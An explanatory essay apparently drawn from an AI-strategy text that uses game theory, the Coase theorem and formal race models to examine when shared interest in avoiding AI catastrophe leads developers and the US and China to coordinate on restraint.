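# When shared interest in a good outcome fails to produce coordination on AI

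## The argument from shared interest and its missing premises

The argument from shared interest is the inference that parties will bring about an outcome because all of them would be better off with it. It is common in AI strategy, the study of what companies and governments should do about increasingly capable AI, because many of the dangers people expect from advanced AI would affect everyone at once. A small number of companies, called frontier developers, build the most capable models, and most of these companies are in the United States and China. If one of their models escaped human control, the company that built it, its competitors, and the American and Chinese governments would all suffer. It seems to follow that these parties will hold back, or at least work together on safety.

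Arguing from shared interest to coordination means predicting that the parties will adopt a joint course of action and keep to it. Social scientists have studied such predictions for decades under the heading of collective action, and they know of many groups that failed to serve an interest all their members had. The economist Mancur Olson made the classic case in 1965, arguing that members of a large group tend to leave the work to one another. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter in the textbook AI Safety Book, applies this to AI developers and nations, who can each act rationally and still "collectively produce outcomes that none of them wants".

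So the inference from shared interest to coordination is invalid as it stands, though its conclusion may be true in a given case. Drivers all want to avoid head-on collisions, and they keep to the same side of the road with very little policing, but fishing fleets all want the stocks to last and often overfish them anyway. Some other factor explains the difference, and anyone arguing that shared interest will produce coordination on AI has to identify that factor and show that it is present.

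### Where the argument appears

In June 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a press event in Paris that AI would not take over the world. Fortune (2023) reported that he accepted machines would eventually outsmart people, but thought this was many years off and trusted experts to keep the systems safe. He said people could always shut down the data centre that an AI ran on, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he compared AI with the jet airliner. He argued that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on board without testing it. Airliners became very safe through decades of careful engineering, and LeCun expects the same to happen with AI.

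LeCun makes two claims. The first is that danger will become apparent during gradual testing, while there is still time to act. The second, the argument from shared interest, is that whoever sees the danger will stop. The airliner example supports this second claim up to a point, since a manufacturer whose planes crash loses customers and regulators ground the planes. But Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave reasons to think that AI companies face weaker pressure of this kind. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is. Some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. And careful testing takes time, which is a serious disadvantage for a company that puts a high value on being first.

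awestover's *People will try to make ASI* (artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability) includes a more explicit version among the counterarguments to its own thesis. On this argument, an AI would need frightening capabilities before it could take over, and small catastrophes would come before large ones. The danger would therefore become obvious and widely accepted years in advance, and since "no one wants to die", people would stop building stronger systems. The argument assumes that clear evidence of the danger will arrive early and that people will want to stop when they see it. Even if both assumptions are right, it doesn't follow that people will act together to stop.

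Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, advocates the version about the United States and China. Speaking in Shanghai in July 2025, he predicted that countries would collaborate on research into keeping AI under human control, according to China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025). Two days earlier, on the One Decision podcast *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he had noted that the Soviet Union and the United States worked together during the Cold War to prevent a nuclear war. In its summary of a later interview, GZERO Media (2025) gave the reason that stopping AI from taking over "is in everyone's best interests".

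People who repeat Hinton's argument tend to drop his conditions. He does not expect countries to collaborate against every dangerous use of AI. He thinks the techniques for making an AI benevolent may be "moderately independent" of those for making it smarter. If that is right, a country could share the techniques for benevolence without giving away its lead in intelligence. On the podcast he rejected the idea of a global treaty modelled on nuclear disarmament, because AI has too many good uses and because no country would open its servers to inspectors. Hinton is predicting joint safety research, and he denies that the two powers will agree to slow down, though some may cite him for that view.

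The audience in Shanghai seems to have liked Hinton's message. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University describes scientists and policymakers from several countries nodding gravely at the speech, but thinks this apparent consensus "masks a profound paradox in AI governance", since conference after conference has identified the same shared risks. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the US and China each saw the other as the problem. Two governments can both want AI under control while each is thinking mainly of the other's AI.

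The argument also appears in discussions of how advanced AI systems would treat each other. War destroys things that both sides could have divided, so two very intelligent systems ought to settle. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* raises this as an objection to its own thesis, asking why a system would "reject any offer if they know that war will ensue". It answers that a system may have a standing commitment to refuse offers it considers unfair, which makes it harder to exploit, and that separately built systems may disagree about which offers are fair. The essay allows that sufficiently reasonable systems might negotiate an agreement, but it finds no guarantee that training will produce such systems.

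### The same shared interest in three different games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show what the argument from shared interest is missing. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or race. Each developer's payoff, a number for how good the outcome is for it, is 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Mutual restraint is therefore better for each of them. The argument establishes only this comparison and leaves out the payoffs when one developer holds back and the other races.

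Here is one way to fill in the rest, with invented numbers. In each cell A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. This outcome is the only equilibrium in the table, meaning the only set of choices from which neither party gains by changing its own choice alone. Many analysts start from this picture, including Abraham, Kavner and Moon in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND.

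In a variant with only one payoff changed, the developer that races alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a lead won in a hurry brings risks that the leader also faces.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by holding back if B holds back (3 against 2), and better by racing if B races (1 against 0). There are two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that the competition between the United States and China resembles a stag hunt, because a company can shut people out of its AI models, but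 one person's use of a model leaves it available to everyone else. This inference is doubtful, because a stag hunt is defined by its payoffs, and a technology that many can use at once may still give most of its commercial or military advantage to whoever has it first. Babic and Wong do not expect cooperation to arise by itself, though, and they call for trust, transparency and international institutions that can settle disputes.

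With one more number changed, a developer that holds back alone gets 2 instead of 0, perhaps because it loses a few customers but keeps its reputation.

| Cooperation always best | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| A races | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Holding back is now better for A whatever B does, and better for B whatever A does, so neither needs a treaty or even a conversation. LeCun's remark describes such a world, where a builder who learns that a system is unsafe has enough reason of its own to stop.

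The payoffs for joint restraint and joint racing are the same in all three tables, so the shared interest is equally strong in each, yet the predictions range from certain failure to certain success. The tables differ in how much a party gains by racing while the other holds back, and how much it loses by holding back while the other races. Askell and her co-authors list five factors that favour cooperation between AI companies. Four correspond to entries in the tables: high gains from joint cooperation, high losses from joint defection, little advantage in exploiting a cooperative rival, and little exposure to being exploited. The fifth is trust, which affects what each company expects the other to do.

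Making the shared danger worse does not necessarily lead both sides to hold back. If the payoff for mutual racing in the prisoner's dilemma is lowered from 1 to minus 1, a joint race becomes worse for each developer than being left behind. A now prefers to hold back and take 0 if B races, but still prefers to race and take 4 if B holds back. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one developer races and the other gives way. Game theorists call this game chicken, and Babic and Wong illustrate it with the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, where two teenagers race their cars towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. Each party has an interest in convincing the other that it will not swerve, which is dangerous.

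More detailed models support the same conclusion. *To regulate or not* (2019), a theoretical study of a race for AI supremacy, found that individual preference and the common good conflict only under specific conditions. Timing was one factor. When supremacy was achievable in the short term, those who ignored safety precautions altogether were bound to win, at a cost to society. It therefore helps to identify the kind of situation before proposing a remedy. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) summarises a review de Neufville wrote with Seth Baum, which mainly distinguishes coordination problems such as building common AI platforms, where individual and collective interests mostly agree, from competitive races, where they diverge.

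### The Coase theorem and the missing enforcer

The developers could also make a deal. The Coase theorem, which concerns such bargaining, is the strongest theoretical form of the argument from shared interest. It is named after the economist Ronald Coase and draws on his 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost*. According to the theorem, if everyone's rights are clear, bargaining costs nothing and the parties can enforce their contracts, they will reach an efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

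Suppose a factory earns 60 a year from a process that does 100 worth of damage to its neighbour. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the factory would have to offer at least 100 for permission to pollute. It has only 60 to gain, so the process stops. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbour can offer it 80 to stop, which leaves each of them 20 better off. The process stops in either case, and the starting rights determine only whether the neighbour has to pay for that.

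The same reasoning resolves the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B sign a contract under which a developer that races pays the other 2. Racing alone now yields 4 minus 2, or 2, and holding back alone yields 0 plus 2, also 2. If both race, the payments cancel and each gets 1. These payoffs match the third table, in which holding back is always best. Given such a contract, the inference from shared interest to coordination is sound, because the developers can sign a contract for any outcome they both prefer, and each then has its own reason to comply.

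Someone has to make the racing developer pay. Daron Acemoglu's 2003 article *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* addresses this problem. A political Coase theorem would hold that societies tend towards efficient policies and institutions whoever is in power, because those who would gain from a better policy can compensate those who would lose. Acemoglu objects that private contracts hold because a state can enforce them, but when the parties to a deal hold political power themselves, no higher authority can enforce it.

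Suppose a ruler keeps a country poor by seizing what people produce. With secure property, the citizens would produce so much more that they could pay the ruler off and still be richer. The ruler could stay in power and promise to stop seizing things, but once the citizens had invested, there would be more to seize and no court could enforce the promise. Or the ruler could step down in return for a pension, but the citizens would then hold power and have no reason to keep paying. Both sides foresee this, so they make neither deal and the country stays poor, although everyone could have been better off. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that everyone prefers fails because a party cannot make its promise about later conduct believable. The deals fail even though nobody in the example is stupid or misinformed. Acemoglu treats mistaken beliefs about which policies work as a separate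 explanation for bad outcomes. Both explanations could apply at once in AI, where experts disagree about how large the danger is.

Some experimental evidence supports the reasoning. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory study, varied participants' ability to commit themselves and found that more ability to commit led to better outcomes for the group, even when players did not share that ability equally. But in a laboratory the experimenter enforces commitments, so the result is evidence that commitment is valuable and gives little guidance on how two governments could make binding commitments.

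Two American AI developers have a government above them that could enforce a contract or impose a rule, but the United States and China do not. Some agreements between the two countries could still hold, because not every agreement needs an enforcer. In an assurance game, neither side gains by breaking an agreement once both expect restraint. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise calls agreements in coordination games "generally self-enforcing". Acemoglu's objection is strongest where a side would gain by breaking the deal, as in the prisoner's dilemma, or where the deal itself would shift power from one side to the other.

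### The premises to check

The games and the Coase theorem together show what somebody who argues from shared interest to coordination has left unsaid. There are five premises.

1. Cooperation pays each party, given what the others do. The comparison that counts is between a party's own options, 3 against 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, and joint restraint may beat joint racing without settling it.
2. No party can enjoy the result while leaving the cost to others. A safer world is a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who paid nothing towards it, and so it invites free riding.
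3. Each party expects the others to act. In an assurance game a party that wants to cooperate will still race if it thinks it would be alone in holding back.
4. Promises hold when keeping them becomes costly. This takes some source of commitment, and usually verification as well, the means by which parties check that the others keep an agreement.
5. The parties can agree on terms and carry them out. In the factory example any price between 60 and 100 leaves both sides better off, and they may quarrel over the 40 in between until the deal is lost. The Coase theorem assumes this trouble away when it makes bargaining costless.

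The argument can sometimes survive the failure of one premise. If cooperating is a country's best choice whatever others do, its expectations about them don't matter. A strong enough enforcer can also offset a strong temptation to defect. Some versions of the argument are stronger than others because they rely less on these premises. Hinton's prediction of joint safety research relies little on the first premise, provided that safety methods can be separated from capabilities, because a country that shares them gives up little. A prediction that the same countries will slow their AI development relies heavily on all five.

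### From rivalry to impossibility

The opposite error is to conclude that coordination is impossible because the parties are rivals. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disputes one such claim: "We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to." Thorbecke (2026), in a September column titled *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, describes a prevailing assumption that cooperation with Beijing on the risks of frontier AI is impossible. She writes that AI developers often cite China as the reason they have no choice, although the fiercest pressure on them seems to come from one another. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* collects the reasons people commonly give for not even trying to slow AI down, such as the number of people one would have to persuade.

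This inference also has missing premises. Rivalry is compatible with all three tables, including the one where restraint is always best, since two companies can compete for customers and still each prefer not to release something that would ruin them. To conclude that coordination is impossible, one must also assume that racing is better for each party whatever the others do, that no penalty, monitoring or repeated dealing could change this, and that no narrower agreement is worth having. These are empirical claims and could be false. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on a 2026 game-theoretic paper by Roussel and colleagues, argues that racing towards superintelligence is not always a state's best strategy and that a moratorium serves its self-interest under identifiable conditions. The essay leaves open whether those conditions hold today.

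An agreement between the United States and China already rules out the sweeping claim that rivals can't coordinate on AI at all. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told PBS that Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to let only humans, never an AI, decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement took nearly a year to negotiate, and Sullivan considered it relatively low-hanging fruit. That description is fair, because neither government had much to gain by handing its nuclear arsenal to a machine, so the agreement required little that each would not have done anyway. It is therefore only weak evidence that rivals could agree to hold back on something they both badly want.

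The contacts of September 2026 also fell well short of a joint course of action. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported what she called the two countries' first AI dialogue, though Thorbecke had written of official talks resuming after a two-year halt. President Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time. Thorbecke deliberately sets a low bar for success, which is that each side should understand enough about what the other fears, and what it is doing about it, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless acceleration. Even this could fail, since a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks might be another attempt to contain China's rise. Shortly before Trump and Xi met that month, the Atlantic Council published *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026),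 whose headline also advised readers not to count them out. The evidence didn't support a much firmer conclusion.

Believing that coordination is impossible can also help make it so. Askell and her co-authors analyse AI companies as if they cared only about profit, as a worst case, but warn that treating them this way can be "self-fulfilling". The warning matters a great deal in an assurance game, where a developer's best move depends on what it expects its rival to do. If both developers expect the other to race, both will race, and each will take the other's conduct as proof that its expectation was correct. The warning would hardly matter in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is each developer's best move whatever it expects its rival to do.

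## Compare what each developer gains by racing and by holding back

Whether two AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends largely on how dangerous racing is and how much each would gain by coming first. A model with invented numbers shows where one game turns into the other and gives a way to test claims about the real race.

### A race between two developers

Suppose developers A and B each race or hold back. If only one races, it becomes the leader and gets a payoff of 100, while the other follows and gets 20. If both do the same thing, they end up level and get 60 each. Racing means taking less care over safety, so each developer that races causes a disaster with probability r, independently of the other. If there is a disaster, both developers get 0. Each developer wants the highest expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their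 probabilities.

If both hold back, there is no disaster and each gets 60. If only A races, the chance of avoiding disaster is 1 − r, so A expects 100(1 − r) and B expects 20(1 − r). If both race, the chance that neither causes a disaster is (1 − r)², so each expects 60(1 − r)². This is less than 60 for any r above 0, so both developers prefer both holding back to both racing.

If B holds back, racing is better for A when 100(1 − r) is more than 60, that is, when r is below 0.4. If B races, racing is better for A when 60(1 − r)² is more than 20(1 − r). Dividing both sides by 20(1 − r) gives 3(1 − r) > 1, so r must be below two thirds. The same thresholds apply to B. When r is below 0.4, racing is best whatever the other developer does, and when r is above two thirds, holding back is. In between, each developer's best choice is to do what the other does.

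| r = 0.2 (prisoner's dilemma) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 16, 80 |
| A races | 80, 16 | 38.4, 38.4 |

| r = 0.5 (assurance game) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| A races | 50, 10 | 15, 15 |

| r = 0.7 (holding back always best) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 6, 30 |
| A races | 30, 6 | 5.4, 5.4 |

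At r = 0.2 both developers race, the chance of disaster is 36%, and each expects 38.4, compared with 60 if both had held back. Racing is still each developer's best choice at r = 0.39, where a mutual race has about a 63% chance of ending in disaster. At r = 0.5 A would rather hold back if B does (60 against 50) but would rather race if B races (15 against 10), so two developers who both want to avoid a race may still end up in one. At r = 0.7 holding back is better for A whatever B does, though only slightly if B races (6 against 5.4).

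### How bad the disaster is

The payoff of 0 for a disaster is a stronger assumption than it looks. Dropping from first place to second lowers a developer's payoff by 80, while going from second place to disaster lowers it by only another 20. Anyone who thinks a disaster would kill everybody may find that absurd. If the payoff for a disaster is instead −D, racing against a restrained rival is the better choice when 100(1 − r) − Dr is more than 60, which means r must be below 40/(100 + D). If the rival races, r must be below 40/(60 + D).

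| Payoff in a disaster | Racing always best below | Holding back always best above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 67% |
| −100 | 20% | 25% |
| −300 | 10% | 11% |
| −700 | 5% | 5.3% |

In the last row, the drop from second place to disaster is nine times the drop from first place to second, and a risk of just over 5% per racer is enough to make mutual restraint stable. The range in which the developers play an assurance game also becomes very narrow, because each racer adds a separate risk and a developer that dreads disaster has good reason not to race even when its rival does.

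Some models assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, which changes the second comparison. If B races, the chance of disaster is r whether or not A races too, and racing gets A 60 instead of 20 if there is no disaster. A then races whatever the level of risk or the size of the disaster. The size of the disaster still matters when B holds back, because then A's decision to race creates the risk.

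### When the developers disagree about the risk

Now suppose that A puts r at 0.1 and B puts it at 0.5, with a disaster again worth 0. On A's estimate, if B holds back, A gets 90 by racing and 60 by holding back. If B races, A gets 48.6 by racing and 18 by holding back. A therefore races whatever B does. B would like to hold back alongside A, but it knows A's estimate and expects A to race. On B's own estimate, it then gets 15 by racing and 10 by holding back, so it races too. B puts the resulting chance of disaster at 75%, and A puts it at 19%.

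Even A would have preferred mutual restraint, since 60 is more than 48.6. The two developers still share an interest in restraint, but their disagreement has removed the equilibrium in which they act on it. Mutual restraint is stable only if both estimates are at least 0.4, so the less worried developer's estimate matters most. If B became more alarmed and moved from 0.5 to 0.7, it would stop racing and leave A to race alone. The average estimate is a poor guide for the same reason. Estimates of 0.1 and 0.8 average 0.45, and the developers would be in an assurance game if both believed that figure, but A, at 0.1, still races.

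Formal models often leave out differences in what competitors believe about the benefits and risks of AI. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries in their model see the same benefits and risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the cost of losing control of an AI as an objective quantity and lists differing beliefs as an extension for later work.

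### What developers and governments have said

Few heads of AI companies have put a number on the risk. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have given probabilities of 10% or more, Sam Altman of OpenAI has said "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said "probably non-negligible". In surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

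If two racers each add an independent risk r, a 10% overall chance of disaster means r is about 0.05. If a disaster has a payoff of 0, that is well within the range where the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoff is minus 700, it is right at the edge of that range. So a chief executive's estimate of a 10% risk isn't enough to determine which game the company is playing, because that also depends on how much worse a disaster would be than losing.

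*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts remarks by two of these chief executives at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Hassabis said "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh infer that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, which would make the race an assurance game. The remarks also fit a prisoner's dilemma, because developers in that game would welcome a pause that bound everyone too. The two games differ in whether a company would keep racing after its rivals had stopped, which neither man addressed. Amodei's concern about enforcement suggests he thinks some company would be tempted to.

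Public statements are more emphatic about the value of being first. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and used it to call for removing barriers to innovation (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). According to Abraham and colleagues, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed its AI team to work 60-hour weeks, which he described as necessary to win. In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited Wu's plan as evidence that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. That claim is about one country holding back alone, the 20(1 − r) in the model, and doesn't address what would happen if both did.

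These people may overrate first place. Askell and colleagues point out that late entrants to a market can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that in many industries this has outweighed the advantage of being first. If the leader got only 80, the follower got 40, and a disaster left everyone with 0, racing would always be best only if the risk of disaster were below 25%, and holding back would always be best if it were above a third. A government that wanted restraint could therefore try to change the rewards as well as the perceived danger, for instance by arranging for whoever comes second to share in the benefits of AI.

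### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates these statements. In it, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

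In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s times e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The expected gain equals the expected loss when s = μ/(en), and the chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the teams choose full safety.

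Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the cases where each team knows its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum of 1 and μ is 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous here, as it generally does, with one exception. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. If skill matters a lot, adding teams can therefore make the race safer. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

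Knowing rivals' progress can increase the danger, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay in front. This result surprised the researchers. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead leaves the winner with little safety. The last two rows of the table can swap places when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, but it is always safest when no one knows anyone's capability.

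The teams in this model must build AI and can choose only how careful to be. The model can therefore show how dangerous a race becomes once it is under way, but not whether the teams could have avoided it. It also assumes that no team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

### Later models of the race

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) drops the rule that the highest score wins for certain. In its model, a small lead brings only a somewhat better chance of winning, because in real research a team slightly behind can get lucky with a new method. Teams that learn where their rivals stand then compete less if they are far apart and harder if they are close. The extra competition between close teams outweighs the other effect only when small leads are nearly decisive. Otherwise, it is often safer for everyone to know where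 the others stand. This matters for policy because the 2013 result might seem to count against openness between developers. The paper also discusses a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a wider gap between rivals raises the risk if they are bitter enemies and lowers it if they are not.

Several models from 2025 and 2026 let the parties hold back, and most of them have thresholds like those in the two-developer race. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that speeds up alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A and B are the payoffs for first and second place and x is the slower country's chance of still coming first. If that gain exceeds the shared loss from a risky AI, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and if not, a coordination game. With payoffs of 100 and 20 and an x of 0.1, the shared loss would have to exceed 32 for the countries to face a coordination game. Both countries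 suffer the whole loss even if only one speeds up, so a country that expects its rival to speed up always does the same.

Roussel and colleagues model two states choosing between a pause and a race in which the winner has a 15% chance of losing control. If the rivals are equal, the race is winner-takes-all, and the technology is fairly predictable, a joint pause becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does. If the technology is twice as unpredictable, these thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speed then gives less of an advantage.

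When rivals are unequal, one may pause while the other races, an outcome that does not arise in the symmetrical models. Suppose the front-runner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. When losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, the front-runner pauses whatever the laggard does, since it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races to overtake it. An appeal to shared danger would persuade only the front-runner, which would pause without it.

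The paper argues that governments and the public increasingly see losing control as a serious danger, which would make a moratorium more plausible. Its evidence includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. As Arbel and Tokson note, President Trump rescinded that order as one of his first acts in office. A government's perception of the risk can change with an election, though concern among researchers may well be rising.

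*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could replace human thinking at most tasks. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. The two-developer race can end the same way. If a disaster is valued at minus 300 and r is 0.09, each developer expects about minus 2 from a mutual race but about minus 9 from holding back alone, so both race.

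*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose from moment to moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's AI is more capable than safety research can handle, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. The firms can avoid this by pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance. When the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) is low, they cannot sustain permanent pacing. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and at high levels, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium.

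The boundaries between these cases depend on how fast safety research advances. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's. If safety advances at half the top speed of development, the boundaries are hazards of 0.5 and 1; at nine tenths of that speed, they are 0.1 and 0.2. A constant hazard of 0.3 would rule out lasting restraint at the slower pace of safety research and all-out racing at the faster one, because a firm that keeps pace with fast safety research gives up little growth. Investment in safety research could therefore change which game the firms are playing, even if unsafe AI remained just as dangerous.

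The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three cases. If players must commit to being always safe or always unsafe, only the unsafe choice is an equilibrium when the risk is below about 52%. Both choices are equilibria between about 52% and 92%, and only the safe choice is an equilibrium above that. These boundaries differ widely between the models. Nobody has measured the payoffs that would determine them for the real race, so the models are better evidence about which facts matter than about which game developers are playing.

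### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) warns only that AGI development "may become" a prisoner's dilemma without intervention.

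*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the bolder claim that no disaster is large enough to stop the race. It argues that the catastrophe appears identically in every player's payoff and so cancels out of the decision to wait or deploy. As the two-developer race showed, this is true only if a developer faces the same chance of disaster whatever it does. When its rival is holding back, the developer's choice changes that chance, and this is the case that matters for an agreement.

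The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. It treats the race as winner-takes-all and fatal for the loser. In the two-developer race, this means the follower gets 0, the same as in a disaster, and equals get 50 each. Racing is then the best response to a rival who races, unless disaster is certain. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when the risk is below 50%. Above that, the two powers are in an assurance game, where they could end up in the suicide region but could also both hold back if each trusted the other enough.

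*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the badness of doom, both measured from a world in which nobody builds the AI. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If the two are equal, it is 50%, which is roughly the figure that the post's main opponent, Hunter Ash, had in mind when he said deterrence would fail unless the risk was "well north of 50%". Ash's disagreement with the post is much more about how bad doom would be than about game theory.

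The post's title is therefore too strong. A commenter objected that the gain from winning might equal or exceed the loss from doom for somebody who expects to shape the whole future, and that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing might be racing to save their own life. Either belief raises the threshold. As the case of A and B showed, one such leader is enough to start a race that the others feel they must join.

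Other critics question whether developers gain by racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, grants that companies are going fast but denies that this is clearly good for them, "even selfishly". She compares them to champions playing aggressive chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. This matters because people often treat the companies' speed as proof of a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers may also race in an assurance game if each expects the other to race, or by mistake in a game where holding back is always best.

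*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Like the warning about self-fulfilling expectations, this argument is strong in an assurance game and weak in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, though it could be stronger if the developers deal with each other repeatedly.

A third view is that there is hardly any trap, because what is rational for each developer is close to what is good for everyone. Developers would die in a catastrophe like anybody else, and faster AI would bring earlier medical advances and higher incomes to the whole world. On this view, people race because they think the risk is low or the benefits are high, and those who object disagree with them about the facts.

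This is nearly right when the risk is low. With an r of 0.02 and a disaster at 0, a mutual race leaves each developer with only 4% less than mutual restraint would. If racing also brought benefits early enough to raise the payoff for equals from 60 to 66, both would prefer the race whenever r was below about 4.7%, and they would have no shared interest in restraint. But the losses from a mutual race grow as r rises. The developers in the model bear the disaster in full and still race at an r of 0.39, because a developer that races alone gets 40 more than it would at parity, at its rival's expense. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about when firms deploy AI. Competition can push firms to deploy too early, even where firms maximising their joint profit would want what society wants.

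Sceptics who hold the third view have proposed a test. If developers wanted everyone to slow down but felt unable to do so alone, they should be campaigning for a general slowdown, and the sceptics saw no sign of that. In September 2026 Amodei publicly called for pacing, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced their support. This is only moderate evidence against the sceptics, because a company gives up little by endorsing a slowdown until somebody asks it to slow down.

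## Check whether a party can leave the work to others

Even a company with no interest in coming first may fail to cooperate, because it can free ride by leaving safety work to its competitors. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues note in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a company pays for its own safety measures but cannot capture all the benefits, so companies will tend to do less than would be best for everyone. Governments are also tempted to leave safety work to others.

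### Olson's argument

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) disputed the view, accepted by many economists, Marxists and political scientists, that groups with a shared interest will act to further it. The members of a group may all want the benefit, but they have "no common interest in paying the cost", since each would rather the others paid. A group can therefore fail even when its members agree completely about what they want and how to get it.

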